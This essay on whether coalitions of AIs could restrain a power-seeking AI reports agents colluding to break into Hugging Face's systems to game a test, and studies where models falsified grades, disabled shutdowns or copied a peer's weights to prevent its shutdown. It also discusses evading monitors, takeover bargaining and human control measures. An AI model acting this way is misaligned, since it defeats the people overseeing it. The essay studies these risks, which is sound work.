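Developers can penalise only the collusion they detect, so this training might teach AIs to hide it better. Suppose an AI gains 1 point from a harmful plan if developers miss it and loses 3 if they catch it. If developers catch half of all such plans at random, the AI loses 1 point per plan on average and should learn to avoid them. But if they catch every plan in one kind of situation and none in another, and the AI can tell the two apart, it may learn to collude only in the second. Developers would therefore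 have to test the AIs in unfamiliar situations, with some monitoring that the AIs don't know about.

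## What AI agents have done when other agents misbehaved

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents had to decide whether to join other agents in breaking into a company's computers, stay out of it or tell a human. Nobody had designed the situation as a test of cooperation. Most of the agents joined, and investigators found none that tried to tell a human.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board, and roughly 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*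 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down while doing it.

### How the attack spread

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program to break into and allows it to use only one particular flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with an impossible task could fail honestly, but many looked for a way to cheat. They shared what they found on the board, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

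At first, only about 20 percent of the agents on the board took part in the attack. After one agent showed that a way in worked, the figure rose rapidly to more than 90 percent. Wijk and colleagues looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 percent of these quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. The overall figure of 700 out of 1,200 is lower, probably because many of the other agents weren't on the board during the attack. Like states that bandwagon, the agents joined in greater numbers once the attack was getting results.

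To find out why agents joined, the investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The model found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted passwords or computers that the group could use. It also found that 25 had been assigned the work by another agent and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

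The agents generally knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

In one case, an agent concluded that what it saw was malicious and that it should keep away. Another noticed that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it went on using stolen login details. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the email was never sent. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the login details for the attack. So one agent can restrain another with a single message, at least when the other asks first.

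### Why nobody told a human

A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what other agents were doing, and none of them tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A few raised the matter on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority. One agent that came across a private key posted there to call for urgent containment.

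OpenAI had not asked these agents to watch one another or set up a channel for reports. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper, argues that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing and that the systems they work in should allow it. A channel would have removed one obstacle, but it might not have been enough, because the agents that remarked that they had no way to report didn't look for one.

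None of the 1,200 agents alerted a human, but they were far from independent. About 95 percent of the attackers were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. If there had been 1,200 independent agents, each with a 1 percent chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. Their silence therefore shows a good deal about how two models from one developer behaved in this situation, and much less about what 1,200 different AIs would have done.

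### How well the agents worked together

Free-riding could cripple a coalition, but there was little sign of it here. Wijk and colleagues report that agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from them. When one agent hesitated, another told it that its score was already lost and that the information would save hundreds.

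That argument helps explain why the agents were so generous. Those that believed they had already failed gave up little by helping. Many also wanted the same general way to pass impossible tasks. According to an OpenAI researcher, the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Members of a coalition against a power-seeker might have much more to lose and less in common.

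The group organised itself within days. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. The agents developed signals for claiming a job, pausing work and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 started using digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages.

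The agents didn't always follow these rules. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody answered. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait. Still, the investigators believe the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In *Silo-Bench*, by contrast, teams of fifty agents did less than half as well as a single agent on the harder tasks. When agents have days to develop their own methods and can split the work into separate parts, pooling efficiency may therefore be higher than such experiments suggest.

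Hundreds of agents also spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI wasn't using, because they mistakenly thought it would disqualify them. This belief spread through the board as efficiently as discoveries did. A coalition of similar AIs could likewise put great effort into opposing the wrong threat.

Other agents did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

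### How much weight the incident can bear

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not notice Sol lying but could not rule it out. They checked some of its work by hand and found errors that they had missed for some time.

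OpenAI set the period under investigation, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not question the internal research model because OpenAI had shut it down. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. About 7 percent of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small tests.

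The evidence for the size of the attack is strong, because the investigators could trace nearly all the sampled messages to the agents that wrote them. The agents' motives are less certain, because the evidence for them is a model's interpretation of other models' reasoning. The search may also have missed some agents that considered alerting a human, though it was less likely to miss a message that actually reached someone.

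The group fits the broad definition of a power-seeking AI because it took control of computers it had no authority to use. But its purpose was to pass a test, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from humans. An agent that helps its copies cheat might refuse to help them take over a country. It might also go along step by step, since none of the agents set out to attack Hugging Face. We can't tell from this incident which is more likely.

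The incident shows that misbehaviour can spread through a group of similar agents with almost no resistance, even when many of them recognise it as wrong. Several researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, so this was not an isolated lapse.

### Protecting another AI from shutdown

A coalition would sometimes have to help humans shut down an AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study by Yujin Potter and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether models would sabotage such a shutdown. It covered eight models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM 4.7 and GPT-5.2.

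In each of six scenarios, a model did a routine job whose outcome decided whether another AI, its "peer", would survive. In one, it graded a year of poor financial results, and the lowest grade would cause the peer to be shut down. In another, it scored 20 of the peer's answers against a pass mark that the peer was bound to miss. In a third, it had the same grading task and access to the file that controlled the shutdown. A fourth compared how it behaved when it believed somebody was watching and when it didn't. In the last two, it had to clear a server that held the peer's weights.

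All eight models protected the peer in some way, although nobody asked them to and they were told only about their past dealings with it. They introduced errors into their assessments, disabled the shutdown, pretended to comply or copied the weights to another server. The highest rates of such behavior reached 99 percent.

The study also varied the history between the two AIs, giving the peer a recorded trust score of 9.5 out of 10 if it had been cooperative, 5.2 if the history was mixed and 2.1 if it had been uncooperative. Models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected some they recognised as uncooperative. A power-seeker that had helped its peers for months might therefore get more protection than a newcomer, but one with a bad reputation would still get some.

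However, the uncooperative peer had not stolen anything or threatened anyone, and the reason for shutting it down was poor performance. A model might protect an AI that fails a quality test and still report one that hacks into a hospital. The study gives little evidence about how models respond to such serious harm.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on the forum LessWrong, repeated the main tests on five of the eight models. In most scenarios, protection again increased with the peer's trust score, but the rates were less stable. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team then repeated its own tests on Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and also got different results from its first run, perhaps because Google had altered the model. A rate of 99 percent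 is therefore better evidence that a behaviour can occur than of how often it will occur next year.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this test, the rate of misbehaviour did not differ significantly between the human and AI peers. This weakens the idea that AIs side with other AIs against people. The models may instead be too reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with. A model with this reluctance could still spare the power-seeker, but this would be less of a problem for a coalition because the model might also protect the power-seeker's human victims.

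The main reason to doubt that the results carry over to real work is that the scenarios are artificial. A company file that rates colleagues' trust out of 10, next to a server about to go out of service, reads like the set-up of a story. A language model may continue the story as fiction usually does, or it may guess that it is being tested. The replication found less protection in larger models of the Qwen3.5 family, though the decline was uneven, and suggested that better recognition of tests might be one reason. If so, their good behaviour would be as hard to interpret as the misbehaviour of the smaller models.

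Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt didn't mention protecting the peer. The models learned of the relationship from documents they read while doing their task. This answers the objection that researchers told the models what to do, although the documents could still have suggested a role for them to play. In the replication, when Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. That makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely, but a model could also reason this way while playing a role.

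Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes openly refused to do the task because they considered shutting down the peer unethical. Such a refusal inconveniences the humans in charge, but they can still use another model or do the job themselves, whereas a falsified score might lead them to believe that the peer had passed.

Information about a peer can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 shutdown decisions with and without this information. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1 percent of cases without it and 43 percent with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure rose from 2 to 83 percent. Some models overrode the instruction, some refused on principle and some complied fully. Developers who test each model alone could therefore miss behaviour that appears when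 models work together, as they would in a coalition.

### Agents that report or refuse

Some agents report misbehavior by other agents. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) placed agents in teams with a peer that cheated and checked whether their final reports mentioned it. Among agents told to expect an auditor, 31 percent mentioned the cheating, compared with 29 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

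The choice of model made a far larger difference. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in 90 percent of its reports without an auditor and 97 percent with one, and Claude Sonnet did so in 87 percent either way. The other models did so in 0 to 20 percent, so the average of about 30 percent describes none of the models well.

Reporting also needs fewer participants than fighting. In the earlier example of ten AIs, six had to join before the coalition could win, but a single report can be enough to start an investigation. Suppose a misbehaving agent works with five others that each independently report it 10 percent of the time. The chance that at least one reports it is 41 percent. If one of the five is replaced with a model that reports 90 percent of the time, the chance rises to 93 percent. Mixing models from different developers could therefore improve detection considerably, even if most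 stay silent.

Agents can also refuse to take part without reporting anyone. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for what a group of agents achieves together, and tests it at several points during training. In simulated workplaces, at least 99 percent of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. Agents also refused to join a cyberattack, even when other agents kept pressuring them. In 300 runs with 2,400 agents, none took away the human committee's control, although most considered it in their reasoning.

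The agents stopped reporting the problem as training went on. An agent told the evaluations team about it in 77 percent of runs at step 50, 20 percent at step 100, no more than 3 percent from step 150 and none from step 186. In their reasoning, agents still considered alerting the team in at least 97 percent of runs up to step 180, so they had not simply failed to think of it. By step 200, the share of runs in which they considered it had fallen to 70 percent.

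Agents that refuse to join a power-seeker help the coalition by denying the power-seeker extra strength. The agents in the Hugging Face incident instead added to the strength of the agent they joined. But if agents that refuse also keep quiet, the coalition gets no warning and no additional members. Developers who test only whether a model refuses harmful requests would have seen almost no change during this training.

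Instances of one model can also take opposite sides. In September 2026, the technology site tbreak reported on a study in which Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind had 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro work on 71 unproved mathematical statements. One agent found a weakness in the program that checked the proofs. Within 27 minutes, fake solutions had spread through the agents' shared library to all the remaining open problems. Other agents examined the fakes, messaged their peers, boycotted the task and filed complaints, all without human prompting.

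The split is encouraging because it suggests that a flaw in one instance's conduct need not affect every copy. An agent's behaviour may depend on what it has already seen or done, as well as on its training. For instance, an agent that has spent hours on an honest proof may react differently from one that first meets the problem after others have faked it. The whistleblowers had little time to act, because the cheating spread through the whole set of problems in less time than many organisations need to answer a complaint.

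### Paying to punish

The public-goods game with punishment is a standard way to measure whether people will give up something of their own to restrain others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for language models. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally.

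If all seven agents were in the same group, each token an agent contributed returned only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23, tokens to that agent. An agent therefore did best by contributing nothing while the others contributed everything. Each round, agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. In the first group, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or to take three away from it.

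| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per 100 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 166 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 88 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 8 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 60 |

Models that reasoned at length before answering, such as o1-mini, contributed less than ordinary models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring better cooperation. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, which complicates the stronger claim that reasoning itself makes models selfish. It also earned less, and at high effort its agents averaged 37 tokens per round, below the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains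 the low earnings, since each punishment takes a total of four tokens from the two agents involved.

The last column of the table, which matters more for the coalition, shows that humans punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o hardly punished and used their tokens to reward good behaviour. Rewards work in a game where most players already cooperate, but they would do much less against a power-seeker that expects to gain more from taking power than from any reward the others offer.

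All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may play differently. Models also differ greatly from one another. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites a benchmark of 25 models in 38 games in which the rate of cooperation varied 48-fold. Teo also tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in groups of four. People's contributions usually fall over ten rounds as they see others free-ride, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Teo concludes that the models recall a typical response to that kind of game and don't revise it as they learn about the other players.

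If that is right, results from these games are weak evidence about a real conflict. A model might contribute generously because it has read many descriptions of public-goods games, but act differently when a rival company's AI asks for half its chips. Such a model would also be slow to notice that a partner had stopped cooperating.

Earlier experiments trained agents through reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts with little or no knowledge of a game and learns from rewards. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, which found that language-model agents coped better than these agents with social disruption, such as hostile agents infiltrating the group, but worse with sudden scarcity of resources. This modestly favours the coalition, because infiltration is one of the dangers it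 would face.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested how diverse, capable AIs respond to another AI that is gaining real power. The Hugging Face agents were capable, but nearly all of them ran on one model. The peer-preservation studies used models from several companies, but each model's peer was merely failing at its job. In the public-goods games, an agent could lose a few tokens, and no player could grow strong enough to escape punishment. The contests between attacking and defending agents, such as those in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, measured skill but not whether agents would choose to defend, because the defenders had orders to do so.

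A better test would combine these elements. Researchers could give models from five developers separate tasks, budgets and owners on a closed network, and let a sixth model acquire more and more of the network's computing power. The five would be free to ignore it, report it, refuse its requests, act against it or accept a share of the gains. Researchers could vary how strong the sixth model was when the others first noticed it, and how much they lost by responding. They could measure the joining share, the pooling efficiency and the stopping ratio.

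Such a test would have weaknesses. The models might recognise it as a test, and the power at stake on a closed network would not be quite real. Researchers would also have to instruct or train the sixth model to seek power, so it might behave differently from one that had developed the goal by itself and hidden it.

Even if every run were realistic, the small number of independent models would make it hard to estimate how other models would behave. Running each of the five models a thousand times would only make the results for those five more precise. If three of them joined the coalition and two stood aside, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all such models that would join would be about 15 to 95 percent, even if the five were a random sample. With a pooling efficiency of 0.6, a stopping ratio of 1.5 and models of equal power, the critical share could then be anywhere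 from 6 to 28 percent.

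## Who restrains the coalition

A coalition that defeats a power-seeking AI may leave people facing AIs stronger than the one it defeated. This danger grows as AIs supply more of the coalition's strength. Suppose the power-seeker has 10 units of power, and each unit can stop one opposing unit. If humans have 9 units and their allied AIs have 5, they can win only by working together, and the humans still have more power than their allies afterwards. If the humans have 2 units and their allied AIs have 12, the AIs could win without the humans and could then defeat them too.

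It may not be possible to restrain the coalition with a stronger force. At the earlier stopping ratio of 1.5, restraining a power-seeker with 20 percent of all power takes 30 percent. Restraining a coalition that can use 30 percent would take another 45 percent, and the three shares already add up to 95 percent. If defence were twice as efficient as attack, the shares would be 20, 10 and 5 percent, and a small force under human control would be enough. When attack has the advantage, people need some way to control the coalition without having more power than it does.

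### The dangers of an AI Leviathan

Hendrycks warned that his AI Leviathan could concentrate power, collude against humans or fail as a system. Power could end up with the coalition's strongest member, or with the few people who give the coalition orders. 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company as much as 1 percent. A coalition that could use 30 percent of all power against one target would be unlike any company that courts have had to restrain, though income is not the same as power.

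A coalition would make collusion easier because its members would already have the channels, shared tools and practice they need to collude. Systemic failure is harm that arises from how the members interact, even if none of them wants it. Hendrycks cites the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert although nobody wanted a nuclear war. Coalition members might treat one another's alarms as confirmation and shut down networks that no power-seeker had entered. Hendrycks still thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with differing goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful one.

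Hendrycks concluded that a Leviathan must never become fully independent of humans, and compared the necessary relationship to symbiosis. Many corals shelter algae and supply the compounds they need for photosynthesis, and the algae pass on up to 90 percent of the organic material they make. Humans have much less to offer advanced AIs. Hendrycks suggested making the AIs' ability to spread depend heavily on people, or building AIs that can't function properly unless people are doing well. He thought such requirements might help in the short term, but he expected AIs to evolve ways round them eventually because AIs could work more efficiently without humans.

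Another of his biological examples applies once the coalition has won. Gut bacteria help people digest food, but when antibiotics kill their competitors, the surviving bacteria can multiply out of control and cause illness. Defeating the power-seeker would likewise remove a rival that had kept the coalition's AIs busy and in need of human help.

The AIs' dependence on people could also fade without any conflict. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that as AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken the control people have through voting and consumer choice. Practical control could weaken in the same way, because people who no longer know how to run a power station would find it hard to cut off the coalition's electricity.

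### Law and trade, or a balance of power

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, is more hopeful. In an outline he published for criticism, he accepts that some AIs will have values very different from ours and will hide them while they are weak. But he expects AIs to compromise, trade and work within a system of laws, because war is wasteful and even the stronger side might lose. Those laws would develop from today's institutions, so people could keep their legal rights and much of their wealth even after AIs became far more powerful. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent, and thought it might be significantly higher in the very long run.

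Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also think a bargain is possible, but doubt that it would last. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows that an attack could lead to its own destruction. If one finds a way to destroy the other with near certainty, it no longer has that reason to keep the peace. Similarly, an AI that wants to preserve itself would keep a deal with humans only until it could safely break it. Bengio and colleagues consider an invasive species a better comparison for such an AI than a predator, because predators depend on their prey, while an AI designed to do the work that humans do might not need humans.

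Barnett argues that AIs will gradually get better at coordinating, so people will see them starting to act as a bloc and can respond. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, expect copies and successive versions of one AI to collude naturally if they share goals. Building a coalition makes Barnett's position harder to defend, because people would be deliberately helping AIs to act as one.

They also disagree about whether the coalition would gain by fighting humans. Suppose its AIs control 80 percent of all resources and humans 20 percent, and a war would destroy a tenth of everything. Peace is worth 80 to the AIs, victory 90 and defeat nothing, so they gain by attacking only if their chance of winning is above 89 percent. If humans control just 2 percent, peace is worth 98, and the AIs would lose by attacking even if they were sure to win. This illustrates Barnett's point that there would be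 little benefit in defeating people who are no threat.

Suppose the AIs are so much stronger that a war would destroy only 1 percent of everything, and they think there is a 5 percent chance that humans will shut them down if they keep the peace. Peace is worth about 93 to them and victory 99, so they gain by attacking if they have a more than 94 percent chance of winning. A large enough gap in power could make them that confident. As in Saklakov's model, the risk of being shut down gives the AIs a reason to attack, so an off-switch protects people only if it also works during an attack.

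The remaining disagreement is whether AIs would need the same laws among themselves as they have with humans. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson (2009) compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. In his view, a retiree should care less about the residents' values than about whether they respect his property. He argued that people could live comfortably on what they owned if robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves.

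In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains why AIs might want to keep that law. The other American states could defeat Alaska and take its wealth, worth roughly $1 trillion. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. AIs that robbed humans would have the same problem, even if human labour had become worthless. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he agreed with a description of a future in which AIs do nearly all the work and people live off the land and companies they own.

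Others think AIs could leave humans out of the rules they keep among themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hen. AIs could likewise respect one another's property but not ours. They might inspect one another's minds to check that a promise is honest, which people couldn't do. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so AIs would still have to judge one another partly by past behaviour.

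Whether an attack is worthwhile could depend on who is right about this. In the last example, suppose that robbing humans also damaged trust among the AIs and lost them 5 percent of all resources. Victory would then be worth 94, and the AIs would need to be 99 percent sure of winning before attacking, up from 94 percent. AIs that were 97 percent sure would attack if they could keep their own laws intact, but not if robbing humans undermined those laws.

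Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one AI surpasses everyone else, if AIs coordinate easily, or if they settle on property rights for AIs alone. He thinks AIs are most likely to rob humans if a separate, extremely powerful AI society suddenly meets ours. An AI-only Leviathan would come close to this. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends mixing humans and robots so that many natural alliances include both. A coalition that followed this advice would consist of organisations that each have their own people and AIs, with no common body that only AIs can join.

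Legal rights could give the coalition's AIs something to lose by rebelling. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under today's law, humans and AIs each do best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that both sides can gain from many small trades. Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because doing so early would limit people's influence over how AIs develop. Owning property would also let an AI buy chips and hire lawyers to fight a shutdown.

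Barnett's view is more plausible for the early years, when AIs are diverse, still need people and can't be sure of winning. A bargain gives less protection if the gap keeps growing, and he leaves that problem to what he calls our smarter descendants. Bengio and colleagues would rather not rely on a bargain. They want developers not to build superintelligent agents unless they first find a way to make them safe by design.

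### Keeping the coalition answerable

The most direct safeguard is to let humans decide when the coalition may act. Its AIs could watch for threats and prepare a response, but would need a signed order from a human council before they entered or disabled anyone else's systems. Getting that order takes time. If the ratio of the power-seeker's power to everyone else's doubles every week, it grows by about 22 percent during a two-day wait.

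The council could also give the wrong order if it sees the threat mainly through the coalition's own reports. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which officials and analysts played senior members of the American government during a huge cyberattack. The responses they wanted depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. A coalition that controlled the evidence could therefore largely choose its own orders. Bengio and colleagues write that in a strict hierarchy, an AI only needs to influence the leaders.

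The council would therefore need a source of advice that the coalition doesn't control. Bengio and colleagues propose an AI that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm but has no goals of its own. It could block any action whose estimated risk was above a set limit. In 2025 this was still a research plan. A council that relied on it would also need to know that nobody had tampered with it.

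Narrow and temporary mandates, such as two days' access to one company's network, also limit the damage from a bad order. But they weaken the coalition, because the power-seeker could move to a network that the mandate doesn't cover. A mandate should also specify who gets the captured chips. If members with 30 percent of all power defeat an AI with 20 percent and keep everything it had, they end up with half of all power.

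A time limit works only if somebody can enforce it. Roman dictators traditionally served for no more than six months, but Sulla, who had taken Rome with his army, held the office without a limit. The coalition's AIs may be able to extend their mandate without force. Hendrycks notes that departments in large organisations try to preserve themselves and make the rest of the organisation depend on them. AIs whose access ends with the emergency would have a reason to keep finding new threats.

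Dividing control makes it harder for anyone to misuse the whole coalition. Suppose five members answer to five different governments, and any strong action needs the consent of three. If each member independently has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9 percent. If they all run the same model and go wrong together, that chance is 10 percent. Mistrust makes a coalition hard to assemble, but it also leads members to watch one another, which makes them less likely to plot together.

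Divided control is slower and less reliable. If five governments each have an independent 80 percent chance of answering within an hour, at least three will answer in that time about 94 percent of the time, but all five will do so only about 33 percent of the time.

Human control of electricity and chips works even if nobody understands what the AIs are thinking. The coalition's AIs could run on chips that stop unless human officials renew a permit every few hours. Shutting them down would be easier than shutting down a rogue AI, because their chips are in known places. But a power-seeking AI could shut down the coalition during a fight by blocking the renewals. The permits would also give less protection once the coalition's AIs could make their own chips or had robots to run the power stations. People would have to keep doing those jobs even when AIs could do them more cheaply, and companies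 would have a constant incentive to hand them over.

### When there are only hours

Suppose monitors find an AI copying itself from its developer's computers into rented data centres. It has 1 percent of all power, and the ratio of its power to everyone else's is doubling every two hours. If the critical share is one sixth, the coalition has about 8.6 hours to stop it, but the human council needs 12 hours to meet.

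If the coalition has to wait for approval, it will probably lose. Standing authority would let it act within the first hour, but the coalition would hold that authority even when nothing is wrong. Suppose such an emergency arises in 5 percent of years, and the coalition would stop the AI 80 percent of the time with standing authority and 10 percent of the time without it. The authority then prevents a disaster in 3.5 percent of years. If it also led to an equally bad disaster in more than 3.5 percent of years, because the coalition misused it or somebody took control of the coalition, people would be safer without it. If such emergencies arise in only 1 percent of years, that threshold falls to 0.7 percent.

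Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and leaders under pressure may not try. Hendrycks imagines a war in which leaders are certain they will lose unless they give their AIs more autonomy, which carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. Taking that risk once may look reasonable, but if they take it ten times, the chance of losing control at least once is 65 percent.

As with the moral parliament, it would be better to give standing authority only for reversible steps that slow the power-seeker down. Players in the RAND exercises looked for "no-regret" responses, which would be right whoever was behind the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attacker might have entered. If the coalition isolates the rented data centres after one hour and the doubling time rises from two hours to six, the deadline moves from 8.6 hours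 to almost 24. The council can then meet after 12 hours and still have nearly 12 left for stronger measures.

Standing authority should not cover programs that spread through other people's networks to hunt for copies of the AI. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, considers these programs speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. Even the authority to isolate data centres is risky, because a power-seeking AI could fake an attack to make the coalition cut them off. The coalition would also need a practical way to do this. The players in the exercises thought the American government was poorly prepared to shut down infected systems, and some wanted physical switches built into the machines.

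Governments could shorten the wait by giving duty officers in several time zones the power to approve stronger steps. A few tired officers would be easier to deceive or threaten than a full council, so their approval should expire within hours.

The rules also have to cover the case where the council never meets. They could keep the affected data centres isolated but let the coalition's own access expire, so that neither side would gain by preventing the meeting. If the isolation ended automatically, the power-seeker would only have to delay the meeting. If the coalition's extra powers continued until somebody withdrew them, the coalition might gain from delaying it.
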